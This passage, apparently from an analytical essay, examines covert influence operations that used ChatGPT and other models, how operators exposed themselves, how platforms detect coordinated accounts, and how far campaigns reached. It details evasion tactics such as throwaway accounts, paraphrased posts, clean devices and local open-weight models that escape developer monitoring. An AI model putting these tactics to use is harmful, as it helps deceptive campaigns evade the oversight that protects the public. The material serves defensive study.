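- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped for a while. At the end of October the user came back and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, now under way. The campaign had kept five of the six themes, dropping only Inner Mongolia. The user wrote that the operation had approached Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags.

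OpenAI used one of those hashtags, a clumsy Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", to check the story. Its investigators found that the hashtag had appeared from late October on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art-sharing site Pixiv. It accompanied cartoons about Takaichi's alleged far-right connections and about American tariffs. Many of the accounts were only days old. In November a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag appeared with the same cartoons, and one YouTube channel used both versions with the same video.

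None of this material seemed to come from OpenAI's models. It attracted almost no attention. None of the YouTube videos got more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv got 108. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days.

The Takaichi campaign was a small part of what the user described. In one draft, the user gave the number of operators in their province as 300, and in others mentioned similar teams elsewhere, which implies at least hundreds of staff nationwide. They ran thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and had a list of more than 100 tactics. The user described operators posing as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident living in the United States, and others forging documents from a US county court to try to get a social media account removed.

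The user also wrote that teams in the province had tried several AI models on their own machines, including the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this. Both models are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the files needed to run them.

Several details in these reports fit earlier evidence, although officials have good reason to exaggerate when they write to their superiors and OpenAI could not check the offline activity. The user described a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. Voice of America had reported such a hoax in 2023. The user also mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal information. The phrase matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation.

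The user also reported poor results. In one update, a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. The user is unlikely to have invented such a low figure to impress a superior.

### Was writing the reports in ChatGPT a mistake?

A large organisation can hardly avoid writing internal reports, because managers who run hundreds of people need to know what their staff are doing. But the user may not have needed to show those reports to an American company.

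The user probably didn't need to show ChatGPT the reports. If the local models were available, the user could have had one of them polish a report in Chinese. If not, the user could have sent a less polished report. Better prose may have pleased the user's superiors, but it did nothing to discredit Takaichi, so showing ChatGPT the reports counts as an operator mistake.

The mistake also mattered, at least for OpenAI. The posts about Takaichi apparently came from other models, so without the user's requests OpenAI would have had nothing about the campaign in its own records. The platforms were already removing the accounts and presumably would have removed them anyway, but they didn't know about the plan or its connection to a much larger effort. It is not certain that OpenAI found the user through the status reports. It may have noticed the user because of the request that ChatGPT refused,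 or for some other reason.

In other cases, the developer clearly found the operation before it found the operators' internal documents. The people behind Sneer Review had ChatGPT write a performance review that described how they had set up the operation, including timelines, target platforms and the instruction to log into each account and check that it worked. OpenAI found the review during an investigation that had begun with the bulk posts. The review was a mistake by the same test, but it only helped OpenAI to understand the operation, not to find it. It was useful for that because the accounts' behaviour online closely followed the procedures it described.

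Both of the Chinese clusters that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 also used ChatGPT for work reports. The reports from one of them, Data Center Bandwagon, were about avoiding detection. According to OpenAI, the operators had studied how Facebook detects coordination, and they planned to keep backup accounts, separate the activity of different accounts and build believable personas over time. They then asked ChatGPT to polish this plan. They had apparently thought much less about what OpenAI could see than about what Facebook could. The later Russian operation Dark Clark also exposed itself through reports to its managers.

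This mistake is common, perhaps because operators think of a chatbot as a private tool, like a word processor, and assume that adversaries can see only their social media accounts. If so, publicity should gradually make the mistake rarer.

### Innocent-looking requests

Many of the requests operators make fall in the "gray zone". The people behind Sponsored Discontent had ChatGPT translate and expand public Chinese articles to produce anti-American articles for Latin American newspapers. Some of the Iranian accounts that OpenAI banned in February 2025 spent more time on materials for teaching English and Spanish than on propaganda. A translator or a teacher could have sent the same requests, so developers can identify an operator only from the pattern across many of them.

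An operator can try to break up the pattern by spreading work across many accounts. One Russian-speaking hacker registered ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses, used each for a single conversation about one small improvement to a piece of malware, and then abandoned it. OpenAI still found the activity through its large-scale monitoring for hacking, so splitting up work is not a reliable defence. But OpenAI might not do as well against an influence operation that took the same precautions, because malware has technical features that a program can recognise in a single conversation, whereas one request to translate an opinion piece about tariffs could come from anybody.

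### Several models, and models nobody else can see

An operator who uses several companies' models leaves part of the evidence with each company. The No Bell user had ChatGPT write image prompts for Google's Gemini. When some of A2Z's social media accounts started posting again in late August 2024, a few of their posts looked AI-generated but did not come from OpenAI's models. Developers can help each other in such cases, as when Anthropic's report led OpenAI back to the actor behind A2Z.

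Sharing information doesn't help if no company has the records. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, as CopyCop's operators apparently did by 2025, the model's developer receives no prompts, has no account to close, and can't withdraw the model.

OpenAI learned of other examples only because the users also used ChatGPT. The Peer Review group asked it to debug code for their monitoring tool, and the code mentioned a version of Llama 3.1 that ran through Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. The police user asked it to polish a report that mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen. A group that did everything on its own machines would not appear in OpenAI's records, so the reports cannot show how common such groups are.

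Some operators who could switch to open-weight models have not. The Chinese operators who attacked American AI policy in 2026 used ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it cannot determine why. They may have preferred its English or found it convenient. Neither reason will reliably keep operators on a service that OpenAI can monitor, because open-weight models keep improving and getting easier to use.

An operation still has to publish something, so it leaves traces outside the model. The Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found some of the X accounts of Nine—emdash Line, which were still posting after OpenAI had banned the operators from ChatGPT. OpenAI says the accounts were detectable because of their persistence and volume, and describes them as easy to recognise, with default usernames, stock photographs, and images and hashtags from earlier Chinese operations. In the Takaichi campaign,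 the platforms removed accounts within days, although the posts came from models that OpenAI could not observe.

Both operations, however, published many posts quickly from barely disguised accounts, and running a local model does not hide those patterns. Losing the developer's records would matter more with a group that posted less and prepared its accounts better, because a platform would have fewer posts to compare and no prompts to explain them.

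## How coordinated accounts are found on platforms

A platform can compare accounts with one another, even though it can't read an operator's prompts. A single account that posts a link about electricity prices looks ordinary. But if forty accounts post the same six obscure links in one week, and hardly anyone else posts them, the accounts are probably connected.

### From shared links to clusters

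In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) describe a general method for finding coordinated accounts. The analyst first guesses what coordinated accounts would do that unconnected accounts would not, such as sharing the same obscure links. She then lists what each account did, calculates how similar each pair is, keeps only the least probable similarities, and looks at which accounts they connect.

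Suppose that four accounts have each shared four links:

| Account | Links shared |
| --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| C | 1, 6, 7, 8 |
| D | 2, 3, 5, 9 |

Cosine similarity is a common measure. For simple lists like these, it is the number of links two accounts have in common, divided by the square root of the product of the two lists' lengths. Every list here has four links, so the divisor is the square root of 16, which is 4. A and B have three links in common, so their similarity is 3/4, or 0.75. A and C have only link 1 in common, so theirs is 0.25. B and D also score 0.75, and A and D score 0.5.

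If the analyst keeps only similarities above 0.6, the A–B and B–D connections remain. A, B and D then form one cluster without C, even though A and D are not similar enough to be connected directly.

Link 1 might be to a story that was on every front page, so sharing it would be weak evidence of coordination. The analyst can allow for this by weighting each link by the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared it, which gives zero weight to a link that every account shared. If link 1 has zero weight and the other links are equally rare, the similarity of A and C falls to zero, while that of A and B is still about 0.67.

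The lists can contain things other than links. Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on Twitter with usernames, images, sequences of hashtags, retweets and posting times. For posting times, they treated each half-hour slot in the calendar like a link, so two accounts looked similar if they kept posting in the same slots. This revealed clusters of accounts promoting little-known cryptocurrencies. According to *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021), Pacheco and colleagues also searched for accounts that retweeted the same post within ten seconds of its publication.

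The method can find accounts run by people as well as automated ones. Pacheco and colleagues could check three of their five case studies with versions of Botometer, and in two of those, most of the coordinated accounts looked human.

### Who else acts in step

Accounts can be coordinated without deceiving anyone. Pacheco and colleagues found 32 groups of accounts that had posted identical sequences of hashtags on a single day before the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest group had 404 accounts, all using an app that tweeted at Donald Trump whenever somebody died from gun violence. One pair of accounts advertised an online casino, and another promoted a list of candidates endorsed by an animal-welfare group. The method correctly identified all of these accounts as acting alike, but only a person reading the posts could tell which were protests and which were scams.

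Researchers outside the platforms often can't tell whether coordinated accounts are genuine. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) used 11 million tweets about the 2019 British election. Earlier researchers had labelled accounts in this dataset as coordinated if they belonged to the most similar 1% of pairs. Di Marco and colleagues call this "coordinated behavior" rather than "coordinated inauthentic behavior" because the data do not show whether the accounts were genuine.

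A cutoff at the top 1% also always flags 1% of the pairs, even when no accounts are coordinating. Pacheco and colleagues suggested shuffling the data at random many times to see how much similarity chance alone produces. On a big platform, that can be a lot. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, so if one unrelated pair in a million looked suspicious, the analyst would have 500,000 false connections. Researchers therefore usually set a high threshold and accept that they will miss quieter groups.

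### When a language model writes the posts

Pacheco and colleagues foresaw in 2020 that an operator could have a language model paraphrase each post. They compared hashtags partly because paraphrased posts aimed at the same audience would probably still share them.

These methods have been hard to test against AI-written campaigns because researchers rarely know for certain which accounts on a real platform belong to one. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by inserting invented campaigns into real data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then added between 5 and 20 fake channels at a time to the dataset, without posting anything on Telegram. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each fake channel in the style of a real one, along with posts that pushed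 a fictional claim, for example that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys.

The test ran 20 versions of the campaign, three times each, against five detectors. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary channel. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

One detector looked for identical text, another for shared links and a third for simultaneous posting. Each was perfect or nearly so against a campaign that showed the pattern it looked for, and close to chance against one that didn't. For example, the identical-text detector fell from a perfect score to between 0.36 and 0.53 when each channel paraphrased the claim. A fourth detector, which looked for similar wording, held up better but did worse when the claims contained no distinctive names.

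The fifth detector used a model that represents the meaning of a post as a list of numbers, so it could match a sentence with its paraphrase or its Russian translation. It scored 1.00 against every campaign that posted propaganda four times per channel per day.

Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. When channels pushed vague claims once a day, the detector scored 0.94 or 0.87, depending on the style of writing. Even at 0.94, about 12 of the 195 ordinary channels ranked above the average campaign channel. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign.

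When set to catch 80% of the campaign channels, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels when the campaign was busy, but 16.6% in the hardest quiet case. Suppose a platform has a million channels, of which 1,000 belong to campaigns. The detector would catch 800 of them at either rate. At the lower rate, it would also wrongly flag about 3,000 ordinary channels, which a team of reviewers could work through. At the higher rate, it would wrongly flag about 166,000, and only about one in 200 flagged channels would belong to a campaign. The lower rate is uncertain, because the test included so few ordinary channels that 0.3% amounts to only about two mistakes in three runs.

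The detector also made more mistakes on some kinds of channels than on others. In the hardest case, it flagged about 30% of the channels that aggregate war news or offer "alternative" geopolitics, but none of the Israeli channels. Aggregators relay reports from the same news agencies, so they resemble each other whether or not anyone coordinates them. A platform that acted on these flags would have silenced some political communities far more than others.

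The simulated campaigns followed plans that the researchers had fixed beforehand and did not adapt to the detectors. The results therefore show how well detectors work against particular habits, but not how an operator would respond to seeing accounts disappear. In other ways, the test was harder for defenders than real life, because the detectors had only two weeks of public messages and no data on devices or connections. However, the fake channels were brand new, whereas real operators often use older accounts.

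### What it would cost to avoid each signal

To avoid posting copied text, operators used to need somebody to write every version. A model can now paraphrase a post for almost nothing, so posting the same comment from fifty accounts is usually an operator mistake.

Operators still need considerable effort to avoid sharing devices and internet connections across accounts. In August 2026, Meta described an Iranian network that used clean devices and routed its connections through intermediaries to minimize these overlaps. Meta did not say how it found the network.

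Operators also need believable accounts, which they can build slowly or buy from a supplier. Suppliers that create accounts in bulk leave patterns of their own. In the same report, Meta said it had acted against about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, which it thought somebody was storing until they were old enough to look genuine. Meta listed these accounts under fraud, but the influence operations it described also used accounts that seemed to come from similar bulk suppliers.

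Operators can also hire people who already have real accounts. Meta (2025) reported on freelance social media managers in several African countries who ran pages that posed as local news outlets, probably for clients in Russia. Together the pages had about 621,000 followers. The freelancers worked separately, but they ran the same or nearly the same adverts, often within two days of each other, with the same odd spellings, such as "fr@nce". The spellings disguised sensitive words but also helped to link the pages. Giving each freelancer different material would have avoided this, but it would have taken more work to prepare.

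Antonakaki and Ioannidis say that spreading posts out requires no extra effort, which is true for a program, but operators often have a reason to post in a burst. They may want a hashtag to trend, or to fill the space under a news story while people are still reading it. An operation that needs speed can't avoid leaving the trace of simultaneous posting without losing some of that reach. If an operation doesn't need speed, posting simultaneously is closer to a mistake.

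A common message is the best candidate for a trace that coordinated accounts must leave, but even this is disputable, because accounts can serve one goal without sharing a message, as when some of them only make others look popular. In 2026, Meta found an Israeli commercial network whose operators called their system "Mother-Child". Automated accounts used AI to write varied comments under the posts of a few main accounts. The comments didn't need to resemble one another, but the automated accounts had to keep commenting on the same few accounts' posts.

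A trace can also be necessary to a campaign and still not distinguish its operators from other people. People who sincerely dislike a politician say much the same things about her as the campaign does, and some of them may have got the idea from it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis saw this in a second experiment, in which AI models also played the ordinary channels. Some of these channels read the campaign's claims and repeated them in their own words. In the runs with a paraphrased campaign, the meaning-based detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had repeated the claims this way.

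All five detectors failed in that experiment, mainly because the ordinary channels, all written by one model, were already about 40 times as similar to each other as real channels are. Real users don't all rely on the same model, but if more of them let AI write their posts, campaigns will presumably become harder to detect from the meaning of their posts.

### Recognising an account by its habits

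A platform may not need to compare accounts if operators use the site differently from other people. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) tested this on 12,064 Reddit users active between 2015 and 2018, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm.

Schneider and colleagues recorded what each user did in each situation, for example whether someone who had just received a reply answered it, waited or started a new thread. They call the probabilities of these choices the user's behavioural policy. They trained one classifier on the policies alone and another on the text of the same users' posts.

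The policy classifier reached a macro-F1 score of 94.9%, against 91.2% for the text classifier. (F1 combines the share of trolls found with the share of flagged accounts that are trolls, and macro-F1 averages this with the same score for ordinary users.) The difference was greater when the classifiers had less data. After only three actions, the best policy classifier scored 91.4% and the text classifier 74.2%. New users tend to begin by replying to other people, whereas the trolls often began by starting several threads in quick succession. Starting a thread gets a message seen, so the trolls would have lost some visibility by giving up this habit.

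The classifier consistently missed three of the accounts. These three put much more effort into replying than the other trolls did, and their posts contained no obvious propaganda. Reddit may have been wrong to identify them as trolls, or their owners may have used them as personal accounts or as cover.

Schneider and colleagues also made the data harder to classify. When they replaced 40% of each user's actions with random ones, the most robust version of the policy classifier still scored 90.9%. They then simulated trolls taking over ordinary users' accounts. When half of an account's history came from the ordinary user, the policy classifier scored 86.1% and lost its advantage over the text classifier. Neither test included an adversary that adapted to avoid detection, since the noise was random and the simulated hijackers behaved like the earlier trolls as soon as they took over.

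The scores alone don't determine the false-alarm rate, which also depends on the share of test accounts that are trolls. If half are trolls, a score of about 95% is compatible with wrongly flagging one ordinary user in twenty. If trolls are as rare as 99 in 12,064, the same score implies wrongly flagging fewer than one in a thousand. On a site with 100 million users, the first rate would mean 5 million false accusations and the second about 80,000. Even 80,000 is too many for automatic bans, and Schneider and colleagues recommend sending doubtful cases to human analysts.

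The 99 accounts are also unusual because they were all run for one organisation, before modern language models existed, and Reddit had already caught them. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's list may over-represent tactics that are easy to detect automatically. A classifier trained on such a list could be very good at finding similar accounts but much worse at finding coordinated accounts that behave differently.

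### A simulated campaign that adapts to its audience

Researchers can now simulate influence campaigns that adapt as they run. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial social network in which AI models play both the public and the operators. An AI manager reviews the campaign's progress and sends the operators new instructions. The largest simulation had 100,000 members of the public and 10,000 operators.

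For their main results, Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 pairs of simulations with a public of 10,000, adding 1,000 operators to one simulation in each pair. In one set of runs, the public's trust in public institutions fell 0.34 points further with the operators than without them, on a scale from 0 to 10. Another AI model rated how persuasive each post was, and the researchers chose the formula that turned those ratings into changes of opinion. The result therefore shows that the simulation works as intended, but not how persuasive such a campaign would be in real life.

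The manager responded to how far opinion had moved, not to detection. The simulation had no detector and removed no accounts, so it gives no false-alarm rate that could be applied to a real platform. Adding a detector and letting the manager see which accounts were caught could help fill the gap left by the other two studies. Olejnik and colleagues list platform moderation among the features they would like to add.

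### Meta's claim that AI has not helped operators hide

Meta has been more confident than the academic researchers. In late May 2024, Dawn quoted David Agranovich, Meta's policy director for threat disruption, as saying that the industry's existing defences appeared to be effective, including a focus on "behavior rather than content". That December, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that covert networks had made only incremental gains from generative AI. He said this had not impeded Meta's takedowns because its investigators look at what networks do rather than what they post, "whether created with AI or not".

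In December 2025, Meta said again that it had yet to see AI bring a "step change" in operators' ability to evade detection. Every influence network in its latest report, from August 2026, had used generative AI in some form, from profile pictures to automated production of text and video. Meta still judged that behavioural detection "remain[s] effective", because AI cannot entirely mask the signals that such detection relies on. But it warned that the defenders' advantage was "likely not indefinite".

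Platforms have good reason to look for coordinated behaviour instead of depending on recognising AI-written posts, because text classifiers did badly on fox8 and better prose does not hide a shared device. But the distinction between behaviour and content is not always clear in practice. Meta used the African freelancers' near-identical adverts and matching misspellings as evidence of coordination, yet these were content, and a language model can remove such similarities.

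A more serious objection is that Meta's claim is based on the networks it detected. A network that used AI well enough to escape would not appear in the report, so Meta could make the same claim whether it caught nearly all such networks or only the careless ones. Meta also already knew many of the networks it catches. Its *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* describes continuous automated and manual searches for networks trying to return, and several of the cases from August 2026 were offshoots of Doppelganger. Success against operators whose habits Meta has studied for years is weaker evidence that it would catch a new one.

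Most of the networks that Meta caught used AI, which is some evidence in Meta's favour. If using AI were enough to escape detection, most of the networks caught would not have used it. But this rules out only the possibility that a chatbot makes any operator undetectable. If almost all operators now use AI, almost all of those caught will be using it too, however many others escape.

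## How far the detected operations reached

An operation can go undetected for a year and still have no effect on public opinion if nobody reads its posts. Most of the operations that companies have exposed had almost no readers outside their own accounts. A few reached more people, and one got a member of the European Parliament to respond to a school event in Peru that its operators claimed to have arranged by deception.

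### Engagement, reach and persuasion

Reach is the number of people who see an operation's material. Engagement is what users visibly do with it, such as liking, sharing or replying. Persuasion is a change in what people believe or do because they saw it. Someone can see a post and scroll past, or share it only to mock it, so inferring one of these from another is risky.

Engagement is the easiest measure of reach to collect, because platforms display it, but also the easiest to fake. The operators of Trolling Stone generated articles defending Konstantin Rudnev, the alleged cult leader, and posted most of their comments under those articles. In Fish Food, two Telegram channels quoted posts by two others, and all four posts came from one ChatGPT user. OpenAI calls engagement authentic when it comes from people outside the operation, and Trolling Stone received a little of it. Somebody apparently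 unconnected with the operation replied "eh????" when its accounts commented on Rolling Stone Argentina's posts about music to complain about the magazine's coverage of Rudnev.

Reach is harder to establish. X shows how often users have viewed a post, but news sites rarely publish such figures for an article. Persuasion is harder still, because an investigator would have to compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not. Researchers at the University of Zurich got direct evidence of persuasion by posting AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where users say when they have changed their minds, but few platforms have anything similar. Threat reports that describe an operation's impact as low nearly always base this on reach and engagement.

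### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, then an investigator at Graphika, discusses the problems with engagement statistics in the University of Michigan's *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, an online lesson. He prefers to ask where a story is spreading and who is picking it up. The six steps of the Breakout Scale, which he set out in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), are a way of recording the answers:

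- Category 1: the operation stays in one community on one platform.
- Category 2: it stays in one community but uses several platforms, or it reaches several communities on one platform.
- Category 3: it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- Category 4: mainstream media amplify it, so it has left social media.
- Category 5: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
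- Category 6: it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

A thousand fake accounts on X that interact only with each other are in Category 1. If their operators also open accounts on Facebook and find no audience there either, the operation moves up to Category 2. It reaches Category 3 only when other communities pick up the material.

Nimmo wanted the Breakout Scale to let researchers rate an operation as soon as they found it, using public evidence that others could check. Researchers don't need to know what the operators were trying to achieve, which they usually don't. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) describes the scale as a way to measure impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted, so a rating does not show whether an operation persuaded anyone.

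The category also doesn't measure how many people saw an operation. An article on a small news site can put an operation in Category 4 even if only a few hundred people open it, while another operation may stay in Category 3 despite a tweet with 150,000 views. Read literally, the definition of Category 6, the last category, would cover a call for violence that nobody saw.

The investigators who write a threat report also assign its rating. Nimmo, who designed the scale, is now a principal investigator at OpenAI and, according to CyberScoop, wrote its June 2026 report on the Chinese campaigns about AI. OpenAI is therefore grading the misuse of its own product, and it has an interest in low grades. Basing the ratings on public evidence gives some protection, but only if outsiders can find that evidence. OpenAI did not name the outlets that published the fake Iranian journalists in Bogus Bylines,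 although reporters soon found some of them.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also points out that the scale suits campaigns meant to go viral better than those that don't need wide exposure. In April 2025, after exposing a commercial operation whose fake personas promoted political narratives for clients, Anthropic similarly called for ways to assess operations that build relationships and become part of a community.

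Audience size is also a poor measure of harassment. The ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement described a campaign against Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese Communist Party who posts on X. According to the user, operators provoked Hui into arguing with them, filed thousands of complaints about his replies and created dozens of accounts that looked like his. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but by late November 2025 X had restricted Hui's account, and searches for his name turned up the imitations. If the user's description is true, the operation worked by shrinking Hui's audience and needed hardly any audience of its own.

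### The ratings from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's ratings do not rise steadily over time:

| Report | Operation | Category | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar, Doppelganger, Spamouflage, International Union of Virtual Media, Zero Zeno | 2 or lower | No substantial authentic audience |
| Aug 2024 | STORM-2035 | Low 2 | Several platforms, little sign of real readers |
| Feb 2025 | Sponsored Discontent | 4 | Articles on Latin American news sites |
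| Feb 2026 | Fish Food | High 3 | Wide spread on social media |
| Feb 2026 | No Bell | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
| Feb 2026 | Trolling Stone | Low 4 | Articles on Argentine news sites |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | 2 | No meaningful spread beyond its own activity |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | 1 | Activity on one platform |
| Aug 2026 | International Burke Institute | Low 3 | Several platforms, some signs of real readers |
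| Oct 2026 | Bogus Bylines | 4 for articles, 2 for comments | Almost 100 articles, few reactions to comments |
| Oct 2026 | Dark Clark | 5 | Public response from a politician |

OpenAI's ratings rose from 2 in May 2024 to 5 in October 2026, but the rise was uneven. OpenAI had already given a 4 in February 2025, and in June 2026 it was still finding operations that rated 1 and 2. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the two October cases as the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI had reported. That is true only if "high-impact" means Category 5, since three earlier operations had reached Category 4.

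Johnson also writes that few campaigns rise above a 1 or 2. OpenAI put its total at 30 covert influence operations in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The table lists seven rated 3 or higher, so at least 23% of the total got past Category 2.

OpenAI concludes from the 30 cases that operations tend to reach further when they get material into real media outlets than when they rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but the scale would produce that pattern even if the conclusion were false, because it ranks an operation picked up by mainstream media above one that spreads only on social media, whatever the size of the two audiences. Testing the conclusion would require knowing how many people read the articles, and OpenAI mostly doesn't have that number.

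### Articles in real news outlets

The first operation in the table to get a 4 was Sponsored Discontent, which placed anti-American articles on Latin American news sites, including those of *La República* and *Wapa* in Peru. OpenAI based the rating on the sites' wide readership. It could not tell how many people read the articles, and it thought the operators might have paid for some of the placements. If they did, the rating partly reflects their budget, and publication does not necessarily mean that editors found the articles convincing or interesting.

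No Bell, the Russian operation in Africa, placed many of its articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched Norway's national research repository and the university's library and found no trace of him. The photograph used with his name also appeared in a Saint Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian networking site for lawyers. Even so, OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles, and South Africa's *Sunday Independent* was among the outlets that published him.

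The same operation did badly on Facebook. One of its pages had about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it, and three new ones had almost none. Trolling Stone also did badly on Facebook, where its pages typically had a few hundred followers and a typical post got fewer than ten reactions, but some of its articles appeared in regional Argentine outlets. OpenAI could not confirm how the articles got there.

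Bogus Bylines relied on articles more heavily than either of these. OpenAI dated the operation's almost 100 articles from July 2025 to October 2026, so it placed about six a month for at least 15 months. Huo, citing NBC News, reports that the British-based *Middle East Monitor* published at least 21 articles by four of the seven fake journalists. The outlet has since taken down the author pages.

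Not all of the placements needed an editor's approval. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where, much as on social media, anyone can sign up and publish without prior staff review. Daily Kos prohibits users from pretending to be someone else, but the posts were still up when Huo asked about them.

The articles often drew few comments or reactions, Johnson reports, and the operators' separate batches of social media comments did no better. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm working for a client. Such a firm may be able to satisfy its client with a list of published articles, whether or not anyone read them.

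AI probably did help with the placements. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told Huo that AI gave the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an operation like theirs would have struggled to produce a few years ago. Editors of small outlets can't always check who a freelance writer is, and awkward English used to be one of the few warning signs they had.

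### Dark Clark

Dark Clark is the only operation in OpenAI's record rated 5. Its operators connected to ChatGPT through VPNs, prompted it mainly in Russian and mostly used it to write reports to an unidentified superior. Much of the activity was meant to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some was meant to influence domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia.

The operators ran their fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman called Mia Clark. They used her name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. OpenAI thinks the operators controlled the centre, and weren't just describing someone else's, because they discussed wages, hiring and dismissals with ChatGPT. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) reports that OpenAI found more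 than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them original research.

OpenAI called this the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted. The International Burke Institute, by comparison, had mostly copied its papers, which anyone could have discovered by searching for a few sentences from them. Paying real researchers costs more but leaves no copied text to find. The researchers also apparently believed that their employer was genuine, so they had no secret to leak.

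The operation's rating is based on a different project. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools from a fake address that appeared to belong to the education authority in Lima, Peru, and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a movement for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Some Ukrainians admire him, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

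According to the operators' reports, some schools complied and sent back photographs. The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported on one such event. A Polish news site then covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting banning entry to people who profess support for Bandera. OpenAI confirmed that the articles existed. It gave the operation a 5 because a political figure had responded in public.

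The operation arguably deserves a higher rating, because Category 6 includes operations that trigger "some other form of concrete action", and if the emails were real, a school held an event because of them. But even a 5 may be too high, since it rests on a single remark by one politician, with no sign that anything came of it, and the scale does not distinguish a passing comment from a month of speeches.

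Other parts of the operation provoked official reactions too. Johnson lists several fakes that OpenAI connected to it:

- a TikTok video claiming that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine, which the fact-checkers at Lupa Media examined in March 2026
- audio clips in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians
- a recording from May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz

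The Bolivian government publicly denied the claim about the water, which is evidence that officials thought enough people had heard it to make it worth answering. The denial is weak evidence that many people believed the claim, particularly during protests, when a government may answer any rumour that could make the unrest worse.

Linvill told Huo that the Russians had used AI to save themselves work, as many people do, "but in this case it helped get them caught". Whatever first drew OpenAI's attention to the accounts, it would have learned far less without the reports, since in most cases it did not see the operators use ChatGPT to create campaign material. Writing the reports in ChatGPT was the same kind of operator mistake as the Chinese police user's.

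The mistake was lucky for the defenders. By the spring, people in Ecuador and Bolivia had recognised individual fakes, but nobody publicly attributed the campaigns to Russia until OpenAI did so in October. Parts of the operation, the furthest-reaching in OpenAI's record, had by then been visible for about seven months, and the operators' paperwork did much to connect them.

### What operators claim about their own success

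OpenAI found that Dark Clark's operators also took credit in their paperwork for events they had nothing to do with, and warned against taking their claims of impact "at face value". Some claims are hard to judge. For example, the operators said they were behind a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had previously linked that story to Politology, the Russian organisation that may be connected to Dark Clark, so either the operators worked with Politology or they were claiming its work as their own.

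Operators who report to a superior or sell to a client have a motive to exaggerate, so an admission of failure, like the Chinese police user's, is more believable than a claim of success. The main ChatGPT user in Fish Food drafted proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, with an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000 for the most ambitious one. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

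Exaggerated reports mislead the people who pay for an operation as well as those who investigate it. A manager who reads every month that a campaign is succeeding has no reason to change or close it. This may partly explain why operations with hardly any readers continue for years.

### Why most operations reached few people

A language model can write comments in seconds, but this does not bring them readers. The clearest example is Spamouflage, a Chinese operation that had been posting in bulk since at least 2019, well before ChatGPT. The Atlas News' *Threat Intelligence Report Shows ChatGPT Use in Influence Operations* (2024) quotes OpenAI's finding that little of this activity had ever reached authentic audiences, and that AI-generated content had apparently not changed this. Spamouflage already had far more posts than readers, so an easier way to write posts did not help it much.

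Fish Food comes close to an experiment on this question, because six X accounts posted tweets generated from the same ChatGPT prompt. The most popular tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

| | Most viewed | Least viewed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Views | 150,000 | 57 | about 2,600 |
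| Followers | 600,000 | 827 | about 700 |
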